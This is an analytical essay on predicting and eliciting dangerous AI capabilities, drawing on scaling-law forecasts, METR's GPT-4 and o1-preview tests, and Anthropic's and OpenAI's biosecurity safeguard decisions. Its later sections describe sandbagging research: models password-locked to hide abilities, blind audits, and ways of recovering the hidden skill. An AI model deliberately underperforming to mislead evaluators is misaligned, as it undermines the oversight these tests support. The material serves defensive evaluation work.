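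This was a success, and it is much more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards because the predictions were registered in advance. But the method only works on problems that small models sometimes solve. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and a very low one takes a huge number of attempts to measure, so OpenAI restricted the law to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once. The tasks of most interest in a dangerous capability assessment are often ones that every earlier model failed.

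### Hindsight neglect

The same report gives hindsight neglect as an example of a capability that was hard to predict. This task tests whether a model can tell a good bet from a lucky one. It won a prize in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest's 99 submissions and 11 winners.

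One question asks whether David made the right decision when he took a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and earned $5. The correct answer is no, because the expected result was a loss of $46.70. The prompt first gives ten solved examples, all with correct answers, but in each of them a good bet happened to win or a bad bet happened to lose. A model can therefore learn the wrong rule, that a decision was right if it made money.

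Small models performed at chance, scoring around 50%. Larger models were capable enough to pick up a rule, but it was the wrong one, and they scored well below chance. An evaluator extrapolating from that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do very badly. OpenAI's chart shows scores declining across its smaller models, but GPT-4 scoring close to 100%.

Google researchers had already seen such a reversal in their own models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the contest's tasks on the PaLM family of models. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. The table's right-hand column gives results with a different prompt, which included a worked solution and led the model to write out its reasoning before answering.

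| PaLM parameters | Accuracy, original prompt | Accuracy, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 46.7% | 54.9% |
| 8 billion | 20.0% | 56.5% |
| 62 billion | 44.8% | 90.8% |
| 540 billion | 88.3% | 97.1% |

With the original prompt, scores fell between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and extrapolating that decline gave a prediction near zero for larger models. The decline disappeared when the prompt included a solved example with written reasoning. The reasoning was responsible, because the same example without it left the 8-billion-parameter model at 14.0%. Part of the apparent effect of model size therefore came from the prompt.

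Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, medium-sized models do the distracting one, and large models can ignore it and do the real one. They call this explanation speculative. On PaLM, performance on six of the 11 tasks fell and then rose as the models grew, while four tasks kept getting worse and one improved throughout. Nobody could have sorted the tasks into those groups from the small models alone. But an evaluator who knew the PaLM results would have had good reason to doubt that the decline in OpenAI's models would continue. This is a reason to include other developers' models in a base rate.

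Performance can also improve with model size at first and then get worse. McKenzie and colleagues found this on a prompt injection task, in which a model must ignore an instruction hidden in the text it is processing.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

By then researchers were arguing over whether such surprises were a basic feature of large models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance on such an ability stays near chance up to some scale and then climbs, so extrapolating from the smaller models does not predict the climb.

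Word in Context is a benchmark about the meanings of words. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and eight times the computation. Anyone who had relied on the developers' explanation to rule out the ability in future models would have been wrong within about two years.

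In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps come from the scoring. More than 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, used one of two all-or-nothing measures: an exact match with the right answer, or a multiple-choice mark for the most probable option. If a task needs L correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right with probability p, then

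P(whole task correct) ≈ p^L

The formula assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say that this isn't strictly true, but that the result resembles the published curves.

Take a task of 20 steps and a series of models in which each generation halves the error rate per step:

| Generation | Accuracy per step | Average steps right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 12 | 0.004% |
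| 2 | 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 4 | 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 19.5 | 60% |
| 6 | 98.75% | 19.75 | 78% |

Progress on each step is smooth and even slows down. An evaluator who gave each model 20 attempts at the whole task would probably record no successes for the first two generations, two or three for the third and seven for the fourth. The ability would seem to appear suddenly. An evaluator who scored the steps separately could have noticed the halving early and predicted the 36%.

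Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the small models scored slightly better than chance. They also rescored multiple-choice tasks for LaMDA, a Google model, using the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The jumps on those tasks disappeared too.

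Stanford's AI institute, HAI, was too optimistic, even about the measurements, when it presented the result as a reason to "perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year earlier and called it incomplete, partly because jumps also occur on tasks that require only a single classification. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used MMLU and a Chinese exam to test checkpoints saved during training. Improvement still began only once the loss had fallen below a certain point, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice or the Brier score.

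*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. The statistic divides the range of scores by the typical difference between neighbouring models, and Schaeffer and colleagues looked for values above 100. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a value of only 8.5, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

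The scoring explanation accounts for much of the apparent jump in arithmetic ability, but not for every jump. A jump that remains on smooth measures may still be predictable. If an ability begins at a known level of loss, a developer can use the scaling law to estimate which model will reach that level. But no one can know the level until someone has observed the ability in at least one model.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probability that models assign to the wrong options. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, but also raises that of the most tempting wrong answer from 25% to 35%, it still gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities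 of both the right and wrong answers.

### When harm depends on every step

If the 20 steps in the table were the steps to a working weapon, someone who got 18 of them right might still have nothing that works, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that corresponds to the harm. The smooth measure makes that score easier to forecast, but the score still rises from about 1% to 36% in two generations. Safeguards that take a year to build could therefore arrive too late even if the rise was forecast.

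Small errors in forecasting per-step accuracy also grow with the number of steps. If a forecaster expects 95% accuracy per step and the model reaches 97.5%, the forecast success rate on a 20-step task is 36% and the true rate is 60%. Over 100 steps, the forecast is 0.6% and the true rate is 8%, about 13 times higher. On most benchmarks, a forecast within 2.5 points would count as excellent.

The formula also doesn't account for how people use the model. Suppose a scaffold lets a model with 90% accuracy per step detect each failure and retry once, with an independent 90% chance of success. Its effective accuracy per step becomes 99%, and its success on the whole task rises from 12% to 82% without any change to the model. Or suppose an attacker can already do 15 of the 20 steps reliably. A model with 80% accuracy per step then has to complete only the other five, which raises the chance of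 success from 1.2% to 33%.

Real steps aren't equally hard, so an average over steps can mislead in either direction. If the model can never do one of the steps, its chance of completing the whole task is zero, which is why a bottleneck can be a sound reason to consider a model safe. It is better to score each step separately, but evaluators first need to know what the steps are. For a step that no model has ever completed, they face the same difficulty as OpenAI did with its 15 hardest programming problems.

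### Methods since 2024

The GPT-4 forecasts required a series of small models trained in the same way as GPT-4, and only a developer has such a series. Outsiders also could not place GPT-4 on the horizontal axis, which measures training computation, because OpenAI withheld the model's size and training computation. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which need no special series because they are fitted to models that many developers have already released. Results on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a few underlying factors can summarize many scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index also relies on this correlation.

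*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) used scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified to predict scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two scores were clearly correlated across 34 models from ten developers, but the 95% prediction interval was 16 points either way. For Claude Opus 4.6, the formula gives about 88%, with an interval from 72% to 104%, which is above the maximum possible score. The model actually scored 91.3%. Five later models also fell inside their intervals, but intervals this wide are easy to fall inside. An evaluator who wanted to infer an untested dangerous skill from a coding score would have to expect at least this much scatter, and probably more, because developers routinely try to improve both coding and science scores.

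Developers can also forecast the behaviour of a model that already exists. They may test a few thousand requests before release, and users may then send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that the model responds to each test request with the harmful behaviour, even if it usually refuses. The paper then examines how the highest probabilities increase as the sample grows. In its fit, the negative logarithm of the probability for the worst 1 in n requests falls as a power of n.

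Suppose that the worst 1 in 100 requests have at least a 0.1% chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1% chance. A test of 1,000 requests, with one answer to each, could easily produce no dangerous instructions. The negative natural logarithms of the two chances are 6.9 and 4.6, so each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the negative logarithm by two thirds. The fit then predicts a chance of about 5% for the worst request in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

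Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the predictions for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the predictions were off by a factor of around 50 on average, but the absolute errors averaged less than 0.02 because most of the probabilities were so small. Underestimates are the worse error for safety, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

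An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when the evaluator could otherwise report only zero failures. But the method assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test, and attackers adapt. It also doesn't extend to the next model, so the evaluator would have to measure that model's probabilities separately.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent attempt to forecast across models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used results from about 7,000 versions of models on six benchmarks to estimate how well the best ones do for a given amount of pre-training computation, the computation spent on initial training before developers refine the model for particular uses. They fitted an S-shaped curve to this capability boundary, which they define as the score that 98% of models with that much computation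 stay below. The boundary suits a safety assessment better than an average because it estimates what skilled developers can get out of a model.

To test the boundaries, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Even an error of two points could mean that 4% of models exceed the boundary, twice the intended share. Over all six benchmarks the average error was 2.2 points, against 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computation. The check covered only amounts of computation within the range of the earlier models, so it is weak evidence of how well the boundaries would hold for a model larger than any before it.

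Mathematics was the clearest exception because its boundary kept rising. At a fixed size of 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on a set of hard competition problems rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest. On a harder successor to MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Almost all of the improvement in mathematics came from changes in how developers built and trained their models, which a scaling law in size or computation does not account for.

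## From GPT-4 to o1-preview: tests that understated models

Developers and users also improve models after the main training run, and often after the evaluation. A test result can therefore be too low even if the evaluators made no mistakes. METR's evaluations of GPT-4 and o1-preview both had this problem, and other researchers have tried to measure the shortfall.

### GPT-4 without fine-tuning

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. The team tested whether the model could replicate itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI provided several versions of the model but did not let ARC fine-tune them (train them further on a small set of examples).

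In preliminary experiments with limited elicitation, ARC found early versions of GPT-4 "ineffective at the autonomous replication task". OpenAI said a reliable judgment would require ARC to do its own fine-tuning and to test the final version of the model. OpenAI released GPT-4 without settling the question through such tests.

ARC Evals later published a fuller study of agents built on GPT-4 and similar models. *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents* describes the study's 12 tasks, which ranged from looking up information on Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign. ARC Evals also explained how the same base model could later support more dangerous agents. Developers might fine-tune it, perhaps only to make it a more helpful assistant, and others might write better scaffolds or build tools that make online services easier for it to use. An assessment should therefore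 consider the most powerful agents people might build from a model.

METR (2024) then measured how much such changes had improved GPT-4's performance. It used 195 moderately easy tasks, such as building a small web server, repairing a faulty one and answering difficult science questions. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its success rate had levelled off.

| GPT-4 version | Scaffold | Success rate |
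|---|---|---|
| Base model, before instruction training | Simple | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Simple | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | METR's best | 38% ± 6 |

METR's best scaffold had extra tools for browsing, editing files and handling images. At every step it generated eight possible actions, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one.

OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points, roughly as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. METR's own improvements added only 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could be from zero to about 16 points. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold when using the same model.

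METR took this as tentative evidence that competent fine-tuning by the developer leaves less room for others to improve a model's performance. METR may have overstated the gains, because it chose tasks on which it expected these agents to differ and spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It may also have understated the gains possible on dangerous tasks, which could be further from what OpenAI had optimized GPT-4 for.

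METR did not repeat the replication test, so the experiment doesn't overturn ARC's conclusion, but it does show why the missing fine-tuning mattered. If ARC had tested something close to the base model, its results would have been a poor guide to the version customers were using three months after release.

### o1-preview on two scaffolds

METR faced a different problem in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that METR received an early version on August 26 and o1-preview on September 3, and tested until September 9. METR therefore had about six days to test the model that OpenAI was about to release.

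o1-preview scored below existing public models on METR's suite of computer tasks when it ran on a simple scaffold. It seemed to struggle with tools and with feedback from its environment, but it seemed better than public models at writing code in one step, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections. METR adapted the scaffold to these strengths. For example, the agent generated several options at each step and selected one, and o1-preview was used to advise other models. The adapted agent performed about as well as the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did on METR's baseline scaffold. The same adaptations had smaller and mixed effects on other models.

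METR would not state an upper bound on o1-preview's abilities. A little work on the scaffold had raised the score substantially, and the model's reasoning and planning seemed strong. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and METR judged that only a small proportion of the failures reflected fundamental limits. It expected more computation per task or a little fine-tuning to improve performance further.

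Comparison with earlier models helped to identify the problem. In its elicitation guidelines, METR recommends checking that a new model is not noticeably worse than the previous generation at basics such as following instructions and using tools. If it is, the evaluators should suspect their setup. This check, which uses earlier models' performance as a base rate, would have caught the first o1-preview result but not the second, because a model that could far outperform its predecessors may only match them on a poor scaffold. METR was cautious about the second result because of what it had seen of the model itself.

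OpenAI tested a nearly final version of o1-preview, and then the final one, on more than a hundred hacking challenges. Each version had 12 attempts at each challenge, and their results differed.

| Challenge level | Nearly final version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 26.7% | 43.0% |
| Collegiate | 0% | 0% |
| Professional | 2.5% | 7.3% |

The final version solved almost three times as many professional challenges. OpenAI rated the cybersecurity risk as low with either set of scores, so the difference did not change the decision, but it could have for a model closer to the threshold.

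### Measuring the gap in training computation

Percentage points on different tests are hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore expresses the benefit of an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same benefit without the improvement. For example, researchers taught a 6.7-billion-parameter model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It then beat the largest GPT-3 model on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much computation, so the gain was more than 20.

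Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But the gain from a single technique varied greatly between tasks:

| Technique | Smaller gain | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on general science questions | More than 67 on competition mathematics |
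| Training on human instructions and preferences | None on many language benchmarks | More than 3,900 at following instructions |
| An agent scaffold that searches over possible actions | More than 10 on programming problems | About 400 on multi-step questions |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on the papers that introduced the techniques, whose authors had an incentive to choose flattering benchmarks. The figure of 400 comes from a line through two data points. A figure can also be high because additional training computation barely helps on a benchmark, so even a small improvement looks equivalent to a huge training run.

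A large gain in these units can also correspond to a modest change in score. In the invented example used earlier to explain OpenAI's coding forecasts, a hundredfold increase in computation multiplied the negative logarithm of the pass rate by 0.65. On that curve, a gain of 5 would raise a 5% pass rate to about 8%, and a gain of 20 to about 10%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, quotes gains of five to twenty times from elicitation. But AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also warns that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. In a 2026 study of cyber tasks, which *MarketBench* (2026) cites, AISI found higher success rates when each attempt had a larger budget.

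*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise that AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia also ran on two openly available models. They compared limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens, changed the prompts and removed tools. They also recorded why agents failed, including how often they ran out of tokens and how often they declared a task impossible and gave up. This is useful because a larger token budget would help agents that ran out but probably not those that gave up.

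### Recovering abilities hidden on purpose

These measurements don't show how much ability remained undiscovered, because nobody knew the models' full ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by hiding a known ability. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, using the score with the password to show how much there was to recover.

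The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and four main kinds of task: programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

| What the evaluators had | How much of the hidden ability they recovered |
|---|---|
| One to four good demonstrations | Most of it in programming and mathematics |
| A few hundred good demonstrations | Most of it on MMLU |
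| Any number of demonstrations from a weak model | Often only part of it |
| No demonstrations, only a check of whether answers were right | Most of it in programming and code criticism, less in mathematics |

The last method rewards the model for correct answers, so it works only if the model sometimes gives one. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a weak model that rarely answered correctly, so there was little to reward.

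Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for biological, chemical and cyber abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their result for weak demonstrations weakens the conclusions of such tests.

A password lock may also be unusually easy to undo. In a toy experiment with very small models, the researchers needed two to four times as much data to unlock a model trained from scratch with the lock as to unlock one given the lock by fine-tuning.

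*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, used a more robust lock, which changed the model's internal representations as well as its answers. Better prompts could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) looks for the parts of the network involved in the underperformance under both kinds of lock. Its method compares the locked model's normal behaviour with its behaviour when the evaluator supplies the opening words of the answer. The method partly recovers the ability without the password or any training.

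In these experiments the researchers knew which models they had locked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the test blind. One team at AISI and its partners prepared five models, some of which underperformed on at least one evaluation, and a second team had to identify the underperforming ones. A model counted as underperforming only if its score rose by at least 10 percentage points when the first team supplied the password.

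The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, slightly fewer than guessing would have on average. But training on a single correct demonstration of the evaluation task restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the harmless models as well, so it wasn't a reliable way to tell the two apart.

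For a capability assessment, recovering a hidden ability matters more than detecting that it was hidden, because the evaluator needs to know what the model can do but often doesn't need to know why it scored badly before. Recovery depended heavily on the choice of training tasks, however. Training on demonstrations from tasks where the models did not underperform failed to recover the hidden ability, and so did training the models not to refuse. This supports Redwood's argument that training removes underperformance only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks.

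These recovery rates are the closest available thing to a measured miss rate, which the earlier arithmetic had to assume. But Taylor and colleagues locked only two versions of one model and tested them only on benchmarks with clear right answers. The password also shows only what the model can do with a suitable prompt, so even perfect recovery would not show how much a better scaffold might add, which was METR's main uncertainty about o1-preview.

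### Adding a margin for what the test missed

One remedy is to assume that every test misses something and add a safety margin. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators first improve the agent on a set of practice tasks, then examine the failures that remain. Some are spurious, such as a refusal, a software bug or an agent that stops early with most of its budget unused. Others look like real limits, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators either fix the spurious failures and rerun the tasks, or count those failures as successes. They leave the real ones as failures.

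Counting spurious failures as successes can give a much higher score than fixing the faults and rerunning the tasks. Suppose an agent passes 20 of 100 tasks, and 30 of its 80 failures are spurious. Counting those 30 as successes gives 50%. If the evaluators instead rerun them and the agent does as well as it did on the other 70, it passes about nine more and scores 29%. METR acknowledges that its protocol may overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat real failures as spurious. It also calls its recommendations informed guesses, because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

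A developer can instead build the margin into the threshold. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. Some of that margin only allows for users trying repeatedly, because at a 10% success rate, a user who can recognize a success has a 90% chance of getting one within 22 independent attempts.

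A margin based on past gaps works only if gaps are similar across models and tasks. In the hacking tests of o1-preview, the final version scored 1.6 times as high as the nearly final one on high school challenges, a difference of 16 points. Applying the same ratio to the nearly final version's score on the professional challenges would have predicted 4% for the final version, and adding the same number of points would have predicted 19%. The actual score was 7.3%. Neither rule transferred well from one set of tasks to another, even for a single change to a single model.

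A gap measured on one model does not transfer well to another either. METR's adaptations for o1-preview had small and mixed effects on other models, so an evaluator who had measured the gap on those models would have added too little to o1-preview's score. For GPT-4, the gap to METR's best agent was 33 points when measured from the base model and 8 points when measured from the June release.

There is also little data for estimating a typical gap. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* attempts such forecasts for use in risk assessments, but acknowledges that they involve a lot of guesswork. Published evaluations often omit the necessary details. According to *Frontier Lag*, only 21% of full-text papers on reasoning models state whether reasoning was switched on. The paper also illustrates how small losses could accumulate. If nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's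 performance, and their effects are independent, only 39% remains. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined improvements have diminishing returns, so the real combined loss is probably smaller.

A fixed margin is still better than none, because incomplete elicitation mostly makes models look less capable than they are. But evaluators should adjust the margin according to how much their last round of elicitation improved the model's performance. METR's considerable effort on the June version of GPT-4 brought no significant gain, which justifies a fairly small margin. A few days' work on o1-preview brought a large one, so the evaluators had good reason to expect further gains but no sound basis for estimating their size. A score that has stopped rising is reassuring but never conclusive, because, as METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) puts it, there is "no way to prove" that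 nobody could improve an elicitation technique further.

### How much elicitation is realistic

The opposite concern is that unlimited elicitation measures a model that no real user will have. An evaluator who gives a model enough help may also supply the ability instead of revealing it. In an example from Greenblatt and colleagues, a model is tested on translating French words into English. Asking it to imitate a professional translator is a fair test of its ability, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. Fine-tuning may also supply an ability. Taylor and colleagues' harmless models improved after training, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that a model was hiding anything.

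Cost is another limit. One technique in Davidson and colleagues' review generates 100 solutions to each problem and uses a second model to choose the best, which makes each answer about 200 times as expensive. A ten-cent answer would then cost $20. A company serving millions of customers would not pay that much, but someone trying to build a weapon easily could. Ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how much elicitation is excessive.

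AISI's answer is to match the elicitation to the skills, knowledge and computing resources of particular attackers. A developer's policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly aims for the high end of what attackers could be expected to do, and adjusts the tests to the access they will have. If the developer plans to release the weights, the tests should include fine-tuning, as OpenAI's did for its gpt-oss models. Matching elicitation to expected attackers seems right for a model that the developer hosts. It is much harder to call any amount of elicitation unrealistic when the weights can be downloaded, because no red team can represent the model's future attackers.

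Evaluators can measure success across a range of budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) runs security agents up to a spending limit and calculates the success rate at every lower limit. If the resulting curve showed 2% success at $10 per attempt and 40% at $1,000, the developer could argue that the model gives little help to a casual user, but not that it gives little help to a criminal group. This method may still understate success rates, because the agents do not know their budgets and cannot plan around them. METR's 2024 agents had the same limitation, and METR suggested testing agents that know how much they can spend.

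## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent: safeguards without proof of danger

A developer that cannot tell how far its tests understate a model's capabilities still has to decide how to release the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, both with stronger biological safeguards, while acknowledging that they had not shown the models to be dangerous. Both companies relied heavily on the trend from earlier models, where a developer would normally rely on a clear test result.

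### The warning before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's safety policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, or ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or use a biological or similar weapon. It adds filters that block dangerous answers, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released early in 2025, stayed at level 2. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes trials in which participants had 12 hours over two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about 2.1 times as high as those with only the internet, a ratio known as uplift. In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated an uplift of up to 2.8 as acceptable and 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Even the best plan written with the model's help contained critical mistakes. On a long virology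 task, the model scored 69.7%, between Anthropic's thresholds for ruling the ability out (below 50%) and ruling it in (above 80%).

Anthropic concluded that the model was far enough from the threshold, but warned of a "substantial probability" that the next one might need ASL-3. After the launch, it decided to give its next, most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company did this because it wanted the protections ready before a model required them and expected to need practice running them. Anthropic therefore made the main decision about Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold.

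### The test results for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the next generation covers Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model released with it, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in weapon planning | Up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more a significant risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
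| Virology task 2 | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, participants scored 25% on average with only the internet and 63% with Opus 4. This 2.53-fold uplift was below the 2.8-fold limit that Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic said it was too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was reasonable, because each group had only 8 to 10 people. If the published margin of 13 points for each average is the standard deviation between participants, the 95% range for the uplift is roughly 1.8 to 3.6.

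The scoring was also uncertain. Graders at the consultancy Deloitte had revised their rubric since the previous round, which lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift from about 2.1 to 1.53, but Anthropic did not change its thresholds. Opus 4's uplift would have been about 3.5 under the old rubric if the revision lowered it in the same proportion.

Opus 4 scored 83% on one virology task, above the level that rules the ability in, although that score counted the best of five attempts. But it did no better than its predecessor on the weapons questions, and it could not design DNA fragments that would both assemble correctly and evade the screening used by DNA suppliers. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a troubleshooting exam from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, was uninformative because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the average expert on it. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found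 substantially more risk in parts of the weapons pathway, but also errors that would have stopped many actors.

### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it released the model under ASL-3 as a provisional measure that it might later withdraw. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the developer applies the safeguards unless the evidence shows that the model lacks the ability.

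Under such a rule, the prior determines the decision when a test is ambiguous. Suppose "substantial probability" meant 40%, and a dangerous model and a harmless one were equally likely to produce Opus 4's results. The probability of danger would still be 40% after the tests, far above the 5% cut-off used in the earlier examples. To bring it below 5%, the results would have to be about 13 times as probable from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. Saturated exams and a trial with ten people in each group could hardly provide evidence that strong.

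The tests made a difference for Sonnet 4. Like Opus 4, it succeeded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a rule based only on model generation would have covered both. The tests distinguished the two models, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under level 2. Sonnet 4 scored above the 50% rule-out level on both virology tasks, but Anthropic cleared it on the evidence as a whole rather than applying "cannot rule out" mechanically. For Opus 4, Anthropic had already decided on the safeguards because of the trend, and the tests mainly gave it no reason to withdraw them.

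### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI also gave advance warning, telling reporters on June 18, 2025, that it expected forthcoming models to reach the "High" risk level in its policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a relative of o3 that can research a question across many websites, operate a browser and run code.

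OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High level. OpenAI applied the safeguards anyway because its previous models were already "on the cusp". It argued that each recent improvement might look minor, but several together could carry a model over the threshold.

Most of the test results support describing the agent as a small step. It scored no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting questions with images. It scored higher than any other OpenAI model at correcting laboratory protocols, but still below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. AI Lab Watch's newsletter post *ChatGPT Agent* also judged its performance similar to o3's.

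The clearest gains came on tasks that required searching the literature. On ten very hard questions of this kind that o3 usually got wrong, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio chose the questions to suit the agent's strengths, so the gap is weak evidence about its ability in biology generally. The agent did worse than o3 on two other exams, but its software seems to have changed during the testing. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length, so those scores probably understate its ability.

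Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could help users significantly, especially graduate students with laboratory experience, but they also found wrong details that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work.

In cybersecurity, the agent also performed about as well as o3, but OpenAI did not consider its earlier models close to the High level and left the agent below it. Since the test results were similar in both areas, the trend from earlier models explains the different decisions.

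OpenAI's argument from small steps addresses a real problem, because a developer that only compares each model with its predecessor can miss a large total increase. Ten improvements of 10% raise a capability to 2.6 times its original level, even if no single comparison causes alarm. But the argument doesn't show where the threshold is. OpenAI had placed o3 below High and treated the agent as High, although the two performed alike on most of OpenAI's tests.

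### When experts expected AI to match virologists

Expert opinion would have been a poor substitute for the developers' own trends. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Most participants expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had already done so by April 2025.

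The same experts put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year in their median estimate, and at 1.5% if AI could match the best team. Many of them therefore thought this capability would multiply the risk by five, but they expected it to be years away when it already existed or soon would.

This was a mistake about a test score. Forecasters later erred in the opposite direction on a separate question, whether a model that passes the test can help a novice in a laboratory.

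### Training gpt-oss for the worst case

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI would be unable to filter requests to the model or withdraw it once it was released, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues first tried to make it as dangerous as possible (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

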